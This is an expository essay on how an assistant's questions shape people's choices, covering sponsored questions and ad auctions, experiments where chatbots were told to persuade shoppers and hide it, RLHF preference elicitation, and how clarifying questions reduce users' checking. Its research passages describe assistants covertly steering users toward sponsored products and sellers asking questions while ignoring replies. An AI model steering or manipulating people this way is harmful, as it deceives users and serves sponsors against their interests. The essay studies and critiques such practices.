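A single comparison should cover the criteria on which the live options differ. An option is live if it could still turn out to be best by more than the tolerance. "Comfort or battery life?" leaves out sound, which is A's only advantage apart from price. The question is as short as "Sound or comfort?" and no harder to answer, but it is too narrow for this decision because it can't lead to an option within tolerance.

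Naming the right criteria isn't always enough, because asking which one matters more doesn't account for how far apart the options are. "Sound or comfort?" works here because the gaps are similar, 5 points on sound and 6 on comfort. If A led by only one point on sound, it would be safer to state the differences and ask, "Would you give up 6 points of comfort for 1 more point of sound and a price 11 lower?"

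The rule is harder to follow when products differ in many ways. If they differ in six ways and a question covers only two, someone has to decide which four to leave out. The designer can show the complete options, as the heart researchers did, or ask several smaller questions. Leaving out a difference is harmless if it couldn't change the choice by more than the tolerance, and the designer can check this before asking.

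Even a question that passes can favor a sponsor slightly. A sponsor of Plan X would prefer "Which matters more, speed or cheapness?" to "X or Y?", because the rougher question gives X to some people who would be better off with Y. Each of them would lose at most 0.05, which might be within the tolerance. But all the errors would favor the sponsor, and together they could bring it a lot of sales. A platform with a financial interest should therefore use the exact switch point when it can, even if a rougher question would be good enough for each customer.

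The rule also depends on the platform listing the options honestly. If the platform removes A before the assistant asks anything, no question about the remaining products can bring A back. Li suggests testing this next, since an outsider can verify a missing product more directly than a missing preference.

### Auctions for questions

Sellers' influence on recommendation software predates the idea of selling advertisers the choice of question. *Double Agents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses its title as a name for programs that ask shoppers about their preferences and make recommendations while also working for a seller.

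*Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) analyzes a platform that can show one sponsored question before it shows an ad. In the paper's example, someone searches for running shoes. The person is either a beginner or an expert and runs on either trails or roads, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells trail shoes for experts, and the other sells road shoes for beginners.

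| Suggested reply shown to the user | Expected value to advertisers |
|---|---|
| None | $15.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | $20.25 |
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | $24.00 |

The platform would show the last suggestion, which is good for advertisers and also serves runners better than the second. The second would show beginner trail runners an ad for road shoes.

The model doesn't ensure this, because the platform maximizes total value to advertisers. Users' interests count only through how likely users are to click or buy. If the maker of headphones B were the only advertiser, every question would have the same value in this calculation, and the platform would have no reason to prefer one that helped people find A.

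Bhawalkar and colleagues propose a joint auction for the question and the ad. Each advertiser pays for the value its bid takes from the others, including through the choice of question, which gives it a reason to bid honestly. They prove that separate auctions can produce arbitrarily worse results, again meaning worse for advertisers. The paper is theoretical and has no data on users. Its authors, who all work at Google Research (one also at Purdue), say that letting advertisers steer a conversation would require the utmost care, and that they are not describing their employers' plans.

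### Sponsored prompts in shops

Some companies already sell prompts of this kind. Amazon's sponsored prompts became generally available in the United States in March 2026, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Clicking one may open a conversation with the company's shopping assistant. Amazon Ads says in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue talking about that brand. This figure measures engagement, not whether the shoppers bought what suited them best.

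A newer Amazon format comes closer to Li's experiment. AdExchanger's *Amazon Gets Conversational With New Agentic Ad Formats And Brand Controls* describes a demonstration in which someone searches for a coffee maker and sees a sponsored prompt, "Help me decide". Clicking it brings up choices such as "maximum automation", "works with capsules" and "fresh ground beans". The conversation often narrows quickly to a single sponsored product. Amazon writes the opening prompt and labels it as sponsored. Brands can't choose which reviews the assistant mentions, but they can supply descriptions of features and uses that influence the conversation.

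There is no evidence that Amazon leaves out rivals' strengths, and someone who wants a capsule machine may find these choices helpful. But none of the three refers to price or ease of cleaning, and a shopper who picks "fresh ground beans" may care more about either. An outsider could check the choices against the catalog to see whether they cover the real differences between coffee makers.

ChatGPT's advertising is moving in a similar direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A few months earlier, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found that the major assistants with ads kept the ads visibly separate from their answers. OpenAI, for example, said that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers. To rule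 out the effect Li describes, such a promise would also have to cover the questions an assistant asks.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between a product's chance of being chosen with a commercial intervention and without it. Li's increase from 40% to 70% is such a difference, with the neutral question as the baseline. A single conversation has no baseline, but a regulator with access to the system could create one by repeating the same request with different sponsors and checking whether the questions changed.

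### Persuasion is a different kind of influence

In experiments, commercial chatbots have changed what real people choose, but through persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a large catalog. The software randomly treated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
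|---|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in a chatbot's recommendations | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference. The large increase came when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and it was most closely linked to how the chatbot described the other books, either adding warnings or keeping the descriptions short and flat. Salvi and colleagues compare this to selective neglect, which seems similar to leaving a competing book's strength out of a question. But they didn't vary the questions separately, so their results don't show how much effect a biased question would have by itself. The earlier *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can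 Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) found that a steering chatbot changed 36% of choices, also through what it said about the books.

Li's simulated shoppers, on the other hand, can't be persuaded because their weights are fixed, and the recommender isn't instructed to promote anything. The loss comes entirely from information the recommender doesn't collect. With real people, the two effects could combine, since a question about comfort may also lead someone to care more about comfort.

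It is also hard to tell from purchases whether a shopper has been misled. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. They interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But groups of about 400 are too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points, and people can be happy with a book even if another would have suited them better. Someone who bought headphones B after the biased question might keep them for years without ever trying A.

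The labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. That result concerns persuasive descriptions, so labels on questions might work better or worse. A shopper could learn from a label that a company paid for the question, but would still have to notice that nobody had asked about sound.

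## Two experiments on how asking changes people's answers and attention

A biased question couldn't change the preferences of Li's simulated shoppers. Real people may answer differently depending on how they are asked, and being asked may make them read the resulting advice less carefully. One experiment measured how far researchers could change people's answers, and another measured how much people checked a recommendation after answering questions about it.

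### What "I prefer this path" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a robot or a language model on people's comparisons between examples of its behavior. Software uses the comparisons to estimate a reward function, a formula for scoring behavior, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly.

If the examples are short segments of a longer task, it isn't obvious what a preference between them means. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two possibilities. People may prefer the segment with the higher total reward, called its partial return, or the one that deviates less from the best possible behavior. Knox and colleagues call this deviation "regret", which here covers a series of moves instead of a single choice.

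The two can conflict. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. It can collect each coin only once. Someone sees the first three moves of two paths. Path A picks up two coins but takes the van slightly further from its destination, while Path B heads straight for it.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
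| Coins collected in three moves | 2 | 0 |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 7 | 3 |
| Best possible final score | 42 | 44 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Path A is better by 2 points on partial return, and Path B is better by 2 points on regret. RLHF software usually allows for some randomness in people's answers. If one path leads by d points, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 88% for a lead of 2. The formula therefore predicts that 88% of people will choose A if preferences are interpreted as reflecting partial return, but only 12% if they are interpreted as reflecting regret.

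Software that misinterprets a choice can learn something false. Suppose someone chooses B because it is better driving, but the software interprets the choice as a comparison of partial returns. Both paths have three moves, so their rewards differ only in the coins, and the software infers that coins have negative value. The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone chooses A because it has collected more so far, software that interprets the choice as a comparison of regret infers that two coins are worth more than four extra moves, when they are really worth two moves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the first mistake, in which software treats judgments about decisions as judgments about outcomes.

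Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding toward a brick wall and another has just scraped the wall but avoided a crash. Most people would presumably prefer the second car, but the first has the higher partial return because only the second has lost points for touching the wall.

When luck matters, a preference has more possible meanings. Someone comparing a winning lottery ticket with no ticket may prefer the ticket because it won, or prefer no ticket because buying one was a bad decision. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add the reward so far to the value they expect afterwards. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, though most existing methods assume partial return.

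### Showing, teaching and rewording

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, so they recommended changing the software's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer.

They taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game similar to the example, with extra penalties for rough roads, roadblocks and hitting a sheep. Because the researchers had set the scores, they could calculate which path each rule favored. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. The researchers tried three ways of steering them toward one rule or the other:

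- **Showing the calculation.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use these figures, and the question was always "Which shows better behavior?"
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the relevant figure, practiced on 18 pairs, and received feedback on 12 of them. The main questions also named the figure, as in "Which path has the highest score so far?"
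- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, first without any steering and then with steering toward that rule.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
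| Showing the calculation | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, questions about another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without steering, people's answers were closer to regret than to partial return in every experiment. Steering them toward partial return could therefore change their answers more, and it changed them significantly each time. Steering them toward regret worked only when they saw the figure or trained on the same game.

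The training results don't show the effect of the lessons alone, because the trained groups were also asked different questions than the untrained group. In the test with two games, participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a new game tired them out.

A further test added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points collected and where the van ended up, including by luck. The wording didn't significantly shift answers that way, but it did make them fit regret better. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the earlier question experiment by voting among themselves. The tunnel result suggests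 that designers should test a question on other people before assuming they know its effect.

In most of the experiments, software that assumed the target rule also learned to play nearly perfectly more often from steered answers than from unsteered ones. The clearest exception was training on partial return, where the software often learned badly from the answers even though they followed the rule.

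The likely reason is that comparisons between paths of equal length don't show whether moving earns or costs points. If each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, every three-move path would gain 6 points, and no comparison between them would change. But a van that earns points by moving should drive around forever instead of delivering anything. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the software learned much better. People can understand a question and answer it consistently without giving the software the information it needs.

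These experiments were small, and the researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or choosing a path that hit a sheep when the other didn't. They removed 33 of 60 people from the experiment on wording. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining people may have differed in more than their training. The researchers also counted each answer separately in their significance tests, although each group's answers came from nine or ten people. This probably makes the smaller effects look more certain than they are.

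### Clarifying a preference or replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is easy to accept in the delivery game, because participants learned from the researchers what a coin was worth and had no preference of their own for the training to change. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same training would leave someone's real preferences unchanged.

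Telling people what to compare can reasonably be called clarification. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves them to guess whether they should consider what happens after the third move. If their guess differs from the assumption built into the software, it will misinterpret their honest answers. The instruction removes this ambiguity, much as stating the range of scores does in a question about weights.

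But the training went beyond explaining a word. It told the partial-return group not to base their choice on what the van might score later, although that is a sensible reason to prefer a path. "Which path has the highest score so far?" also has a correct answer for anyone who knows the rules, so it is closer to an arithmetic problem than a question about preferences. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, averaging 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. People trained on partial return followed the rule in about three quarters of their answers, even though many had doubts about it.

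Whether this matters depends on what the software does with the answers. Suppose someone prefers Path B overall but answers that Path A has the higher score so far. If the software uses the answer only to learn one part of what the person values, that coins are worth something, and then plans the whole route, it can still choose B. If it treats the answer as an overall preference for Path A, the training replaces the person's preference with one they don't hold.

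When people are assigned a score, researchers can check which of these has happened by looking at how well the van performs, but a traveler or a patient has no such score. The best substitute may be to show them the resulting plan and ask whether they want it, using words whose meaning the training hasn't changed. This check is limited if the person forms a preference only on seeing the options, because there is then no earlier preference to compare with the answer.

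Untrained people's answers also depend on how they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the behavior they thought it should have. Telling people how software will use their answers may therefore change those answers, which is a reason to record what they were told but not to withhold the information.

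### Checking the response after answering questions

A clarifying question can also affect how people treat the assistant's response. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, half of whom answered questions before receiving a recommendation.

Each participant worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or booking a group dinner. Each decision had three parts. Every part had a requirement that the response had to meet and a preference that the instructions left open. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could choose who would install it. The assistant asked about this preference by offering two options:

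- "Put it on yourself — but your problem if the door sticks"
- "Have someone fit it — but a visit charge on top"

Each option includes a benefit and a downside, so people can see that they are giving something up. But the question leaves out how large the charge is and how likely the door is to stick. Someone who would pay $30 for installation but not $150 has to guess the charge.

The assistant asked one group about two of the three parts and followed their answers, while the other group was asked nothing. Everyone then received a response of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. Of the three responses each person received, one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. In the lock example, the faulty response recommended a product the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but its mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot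 the mistake by comparing the response with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, responses with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the error in a written request | 38% | 30% |
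| Later said they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The differences in review time, acceptance and the felt need to double-check were statistically significant, but the differences in pointing out and noticing errors were not. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that questions made people overlook more mistakes overall.

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones. People who had answered questions were more willing to accept any response, but they distinguished good ones from bad ones about as well as the other group. How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. In the experiment, two thirds of the responses were faulty. If the same increases held for an assistant that made an error in 5% of its responses, people would accept about 140 more correct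 responses and 6 or 7 more faulty ones for every thousand responses it gave.

The clearest evidence is that people who had answered questions accepted more faulty responses mainly when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, even though they spent less time on the whole response. They accepted the response in 60% of these cases and pointed out the error in 23%. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted the response in 43% of cases and pointed out the error in 37%, close to the 39% and 38% for people who had answered no questions.

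Even when people later said they had noticed a particular mistake, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases across both groups. Some may have thought the requirement didn't matter much, since nobody was really going to install the lock.

Participants' own accounts wouldn't have revealed most of this. They rated the questions as useful and not much effort, and 81% agreed at least slightly that being asked made them trust the final response more. But general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those who answered questions did feel better understood and more satisfied, so a company that measured only satisfaction would see a clear improvement.

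### Being asked and getting a response that fits

Zheng and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference in acceptance is unlikely to come from differences between the people. They also made each of the 18 possible errors appear equally often in a part the assistant had asked about and in a part it hadn't. Some errors being easier to find therefore can't explain the gap between 60% and 43%.

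However, the people who answered questions also received responses that fitted their answers. The software chose at random between the two options for any paragraph it hadn't asked about. Without questions, each of the three paragraphs had a 50% chance of matching the person's preference, so all three matched one time in eight. With two questions, all three matched half the time. The people who were asked therefore had more reason to accept the response, whether or not being asked had made them less careful.

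The share of responses for which people wrote a request for a different option because of personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, and the share with any written request fell from 54% to 40%. Better fit therefore probably accounts for a good part of the increase in acceptance, and that part is what clarifying questions are supposed to achieve.

The same problem affects the comparison between parts. A paragraph on a part the assistant had asked about always matched the person's choice, while a paragraph on the remaining part matched it only half the time. People may have looked more closely at the remaining part because the assistant hadn't asked about it, or because the paragraph recommended something they didn't want. If a paragraph gets their preference wrong, people may reread it and notice that it also breaks a requirement.

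Zheng and colleagues think both explanations contribute. They suggest that once people have answered a question and seen their answer reflected in the response, they feel that this part of the task is settled. They note in support that people who answered questions reported fewer things to keep track of and less need to double-check, which fit alone may not explain. Their suggestion is plausible, but a response that suits someone well could also make them feel less need to check it.

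People who answered questions may also have spent less time reviewing the response because they had already thought about two parts of the decision and so understood it faster. Review time was measured from when the response was complete and excluded the time spent answering, so the experiment doesn't show that they spent less time on the decision as a whole.

Two additional groups would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a response that fits one's preferences. The researchers could collect the first group's preferences a week earlier, in an unrelated questionnaire, and use them without asking anything during the task. They could ask the second group the usual questions but choose the options at random. Fit would be responsible if the first group checked less, and being asked would be responsible if the second group did. However, the second group might notice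 that the assistant had ignored their answers and become more careful.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. If people rarely find factual errors anyway, questions can't make them check facts much less. The participants also had little at stake, and someone spending their own money might check every part whatever the assistant had asked.

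### A limit on the answer doesn't limit the effect of asking

The answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had very little influence on the recommendation. Each one selected between two versions of one paragraph and didn't change a requirement, any other paragraph or the next decision, so it met a strict standard of bounded influence. Yet people who gave these answers were more likely to accept a broken requirement in the same part of the response.

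The usual calculation of whether a question is worth asking leaves out this effect, because it assumes that the person will check the result as carefully as before. For Plans X and Y, asking "X or Y?" improved the expected value by about 0.018. Suppose the booking also has a 20% chance of breaking one of the client's requirements, and missing the mistake would reduce the value by 0.5. In the experiment, people left a faulty paragraph unchanged in 72% of cases if the assistant had asked about that part, and in 59% if it hadn't. If asking made the client 13 percentage points more likely to miss the mistake, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.013, which would cancel most of the benefit before counting any effort.

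The 13 points come from one experiment and partly reflect better fit, so this is only an illustration. But a designer can't remove the loss by restricting what the answer may change, because the mistake is in something the answer doesn't control. For example, the booking could be for the wrong day even if the client's weight on speed is right.

A question might have this effect even if its answer can't change the recommendation, because the client might still feel that someone had considered their needs, and so check the booking less. A seller could exploit this by asking friendly questions and ignoring the replies. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such questions, because their assistant always followed the answers it received.

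The two experiments suggest that assistants should do more of their own checking on the parts they have asked about, since people are most likely to miss errors there. For the smart lock, the assistant would compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline after the person has chosen to install it themselves. That choice settles only who installs the lock, so the assistant still needs to check whether it will arrive in time.

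## Writing the question and stating what each answer will do

A client can't judge Plans X and Y until their scores stand for something familiar. Suppose both are train journeys that a travel agent's software scores on speed and cheapness. Speed runs from 0 for a ten-hour journey to 1 for a five-hour one, and cheapness runs from 0 for a $300 ticket to 1 for a $100 ticket. Plan X then takes 5½ hours and costs $260, and Plan Y takes 7½ hours and costs $160.

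### Building the question

The software starts with the switch point. The fast train saves two hours and costs $100 more, so it suits clients who value an hour at more than $50. This is the earlier switch point, a weight of 5/9 on speed, restated in units a client can recognize.

The next step is to check whether a question is needed. The client's earlier answers put the weight on speed at 0.4 or more, so an hour is worth at least about $27 to them here. For someone at that lower limit, the fast train would be about $47 worse than the slow one. For someone who cares only about time, the slow train would waste two hours. A tolerance of 0.05 is about $17 to the first person and 15 minutes to the second. Neither train is within tolerance for both, so a question is needed.

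Before asking, the software also looks for a third train that would be good enough for every open preference. If it finds none, it can ask the client to choose between the two real trains.

The table shows the finished message beside a worse one.

| | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which matters more to you, speed or price?" | "The fast train takes 5½ hours and costs $260. The slow train takes 7½ hours and costs $160. They are otherwise the same. Would you rather pay $100 more and arrive two hours sooner, or save $100 and arrive two hours later?" |
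| Effect of the answer | "We'll use your answer to personalize your travel." | "Your answer decides only which of these two trains we book. The most it can change is $100 and two hours." |
| How long it holds | Not stated | "We won't use it for other trips." |
| Changing it | Not stated | "You can switch trains until 6 p.m. tomorrow." |
| No answer | Not stated | "If we don't hear from you by 6 p.m. today, we'll book the fast train, which is within the $300 you approved." |

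On these scales, "speed matters more" means that an hour is worth more than $40, which no client could guess. A client who values an hour at $45 would truthfully answer "speed", get the fast train and be $10 worse off. Later losses could be much larger, because "personalize your travel" doesn't limit how the software uses the answer. If the software booked the fastest train every time, it might spend $160 to save the same client an hour and a half, a loss of more than $90.

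The good version works only if "otherwise the same" is true. If the fast train also required changing trains at midnight, leaving that out would be the same mistake as leaving sound out of the headphone question.

### What happens after each reply

| Reply | What the software does | What it does not infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast train" | Books it for $260 | That the client would pay more than $100 to save two hours, or wants the fastest train on other trips |
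| "Slow train" | Books it for $160 and holds a seat on the fast train until 6 p.m. tomorrow | That the client can't afford $260, or would refuse the fast train at a lower price |
| "Not sure" | Shows the arrival times, 5:30 and 7:30 p.m., and leaves the question open until the deadline | That two hours and $100 are worth the same to the client |
| "Neither" | Books nothing, asks what is wrong with both trains and searches again | Anything about how the client weighs time against money |
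| No reply | Books the fast train at the deadline | That the client prefers it |

"Not sure" and "neither" need separate buttons. Someone who is unsure may only need to learn that the fast train arrives in time for dinner, while someone who rejects both trains may have a reason the comparison left out.

The fast train is the default because its worst-case regret is smaller, but being the default doesn't authorize the software to spend the client's money. If the client had approved only $200, the software would have to keep the question open or book within that limit.

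Fares may also change before the software books anything. If the fast train drops to $230, someone who chose it at $260 will still want it. Someone who chose the slow train might not, because each hour saved now costs $35 instead of $50, so the software should ask again. If the fast train's fare rises instead, the software should ask again only if the person chose the fast train.

### What a mistake can cost

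A client who should have taken the fast train but answers "slow train" loses up to 0.40, or two hours. A client who makes the opposite mistake loses up to 0.14, or about $47, which is the extra $100 minus the $53 that two hours are worth to someone at the lower limit. If all the open weights are equally likely, the average loss from pressing the wrong button is also larger for people who need the fast train (0.20) than for people who need the slow one (0.07).

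The first mistake should therefore be easier to correct. If the client answers "slow train", the software holds a seat on the fast train at no charge and sends one reminder with a button for switching. If the client answers "fast train", they can still switch, but the software sends no reminder because it would take up their attention to prevent a smaller loss.

These figures depend on the client's earlier answers being right. If an hour is really worth nothing to them, answering "fast train" by mistake costs them the full $100. The message avoids this by giving the limit as $100 and two hours, which is true whatever the client's preferences are.

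### Naming the rejected train

A confirmation gives people another chance to notice a mistake. After booking the slow train, the software could write: "The fast train would have arrived two hours sooner for $100 more. You told us that wasn't worth it on this trip."

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested explanations of this kind with a delivery robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each explanation followed a template that described an alternative route, how much it would improve some results and worsen others, and the robot's decision that the improvement was not worth it.

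The analysis covered 99 people. Each received a set of prices to use as their preferences, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and judged whether each of three robot routes was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw each route on a map with its expected results. About half also saw explanations that compared the route with one to three alternatives.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). For a typical participant and route, the fitted model implies these chances of being right:

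| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best for the assigned prices | 68% | 89% |
| Another route was better | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people missed more than half of the unsuitable routes and were about as confident in those judgments as in their other judgments. This is a good reason not to treat a client's silence after a booking as approval.

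The experiment doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. People need to know the alternatives to tell whether a route is the best one, and the explanations gave the figures along with the reasoning. The figures alone might have worked as well. The participants also applied prices the researchers had given them, with a calculator if they wanted one, so they never had to work out what they themselves would give up. The train client has already seen both options, so the confirmation mainly helps them catch a misreading or a wrong button press.

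### Keeping the answer where the client can change it

A confirmation can get lost among other messages, so the software should also list the answer in one place: "Trip on May 4: two hours sooner not worth $100. Applies to this trip only. Change." Programmers who use coding agents have a similar problem, because an agent's many design decisions are hard to find later in a long plan or conversation.

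*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, a tool that asks programmers yes-or-no questions about the software they want, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Aporia gives reasons for each answer and links to the relevant code. Programmers can add a comment, and every answer goes into a list they can edit. The tool also turns each answer into tests of the finished code.

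Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, a standard coding agent. Both tools used the same language model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules it followed. Their descriptions contradicted the code in 4.7% of cases with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers.

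Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5, higher than the questions or the tests, and three changed a decision during the session. Many barely looked at the tests, which took longer to read. This suggests that the train client should get a one-line record instead of a full account of how the software chose. But the experiment compared whole tools, so the list may not have caused the improvement. Each session also lasted only about 90 minutes, too short to show how long an answer should stay in effect.

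Kasibatla and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because people in early trials found writing out every answer too much work. But some participants tended to answer "yes" without thinking much, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Supporting information could also sway people. Another participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after learning that the existing code already had one.

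In the train example, the harm from an automatic "yes" depends on the wording. If the software asks, "Is arriving two hours sooner worth $100?", an automatic "yes" could cost the client about $47. If it asks, "Is saving $100 worth arriving two hours later?", an automatic "yes" could make them arrive two hours later. With buttons labeled "Fast train, $260" and "Slow train, $160", neither choice means saying "yes", although people might still favor whichever button comes first.

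### Using the answer for later trips

The agent may want to stop asking the same client about every journey. To use the answer again, it needs a new statement of what the answer does, because the limit of $100 and two hours covers a single trip. After "fast train", the software could offer this rule:

> "For your next three trips, we'll book the faster train if it costs at most $50 extra per hour saved and at most $100 extra in total. Otherwise, we'll ask you."

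After "slow train", the rule would be to book the slower train if each hour saved costs at least $50 and the difference is no more than two hours. With these restrictions, the possible losses grow in proportion to the number of trips:

| Trips covered | Most a mistaken "fast train" can cost | Most a mistaken "slow train" can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47 (0.14) | 2 hours (0.40) |
| 3 | $140 (0.42) | 6 hours (1.20) |
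| 10 | $467 (1.40) | 20 hours (4.00) |

If the answer covers ten trips, a reminder the next day is no longer enough. The software should name the stored rule each time it applies that rule, so that the client can correct a mistake after one trip instead of ten.

The rules also assume that every hour is worth the same. A train that saves ten minutes for $8 satisfies the first rule, but the client may have no use for ten minutes. Requiring a saving of at least an hour would exclude such cases. The client may also value time differently on a holiday than on the way to a meeting, so the rule should specify the kind of trip.

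### When people have a reason to answer truthfully

A good question states exactly what each answer will do, which lets clients choose the one that gets them what they want. Economists have studied the possibility of such strategic answers in surveys about public projects.

In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (2010), Carson and Groves defend a theory they published in 2007. They call a survey question consequential if the person answering thinks the answer might influence a decision they care about. People then have a reason to give whichever answer leads to the result they prefer. If a question is inconsequential, every answer has the same effect on the person, so they have no incentive to tell the truth, though they still may, and economic theory can't predict what they will say.

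A consequential question doesn't guarantee truthful answers. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) explains when a yes-or-no vote on a public project gives people no reason to misreport. The result must bind everyone, including those who voted against it, and the vote must not affect any other offer people might receive.

The question about the trains meets similar conditions. Each answer leads to a booking, and neither affects what the client can buy later. Carson, Groves and Machina give a comparable example in an early version of the theory, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). A bar owner asks customers whether to replace the only draft beer, which costs $1, with an imported one for $2. Customers should choose the beer they would rather have available at its price. The owner can't tell from their answers how many beers they would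 drink, just as the client's answer doesn't show how often the client would take the fast train.

Small changes can remove the incentive to be truthful:

- "Would you use a faster train if we offered one for $260?" commits the client to nothing. Anyone who might want the train should say "yes" to encourage the company to offer it, and decide later whether to buy a ticket.
- Asking "What about $80?" after someone refuses to pay $100 suggests that the price is negotiable. They may refuse again in the hope of a better offer, even if the train is worth $80 to them.

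The 2000 draft describes the same problem in votes on school funding. In many areas, if voters reject a school board's proposal, the board can then propose only a smaller, cheaper one. People who prefer the first proposal to no change may still vote against it to get the smaller one. The software should therefore ask about a price that the client can get, and ask again only if that price changes.

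### Evidence that consequences change answers

In an experiment by Landry and List that Poe and Vossler describe, visitors to a sports card show voted on whether everyone in the room should buy a souvenir ticket stub. Some votes were binding, some had a 50% chance of being binding, and some had no effect. Carson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different ticket. The table shows the share who voted "yes":

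| Experiment and price | Binding | 50% chance | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and List, $5 | 33% | 32% | 84% |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19% | 20% | 75% |
| Carson and colleagues, $10 | 46% | 48% | 60% |

When people had a one-in-two chance of having to pay, they voted much as people did when payment was certain. In the second experiment, the result was similar even with a 20% chance, and 44% voted "yes". Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, conclude more cautiously from a field experiment that truthful answers are possible if people see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

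None of these votes could show what a ticket was worth to each person. In laboratory experiments, researchers have instead told each participant how much money they would receive if a proposal passed. Poe and Vossler combine four such studies and find that 556 of 603 votes, or 92%, matched the participant's financial interest. Most of the mistakes came when little money was at stake, although some students in one group voted against their interest with $2 at stake.

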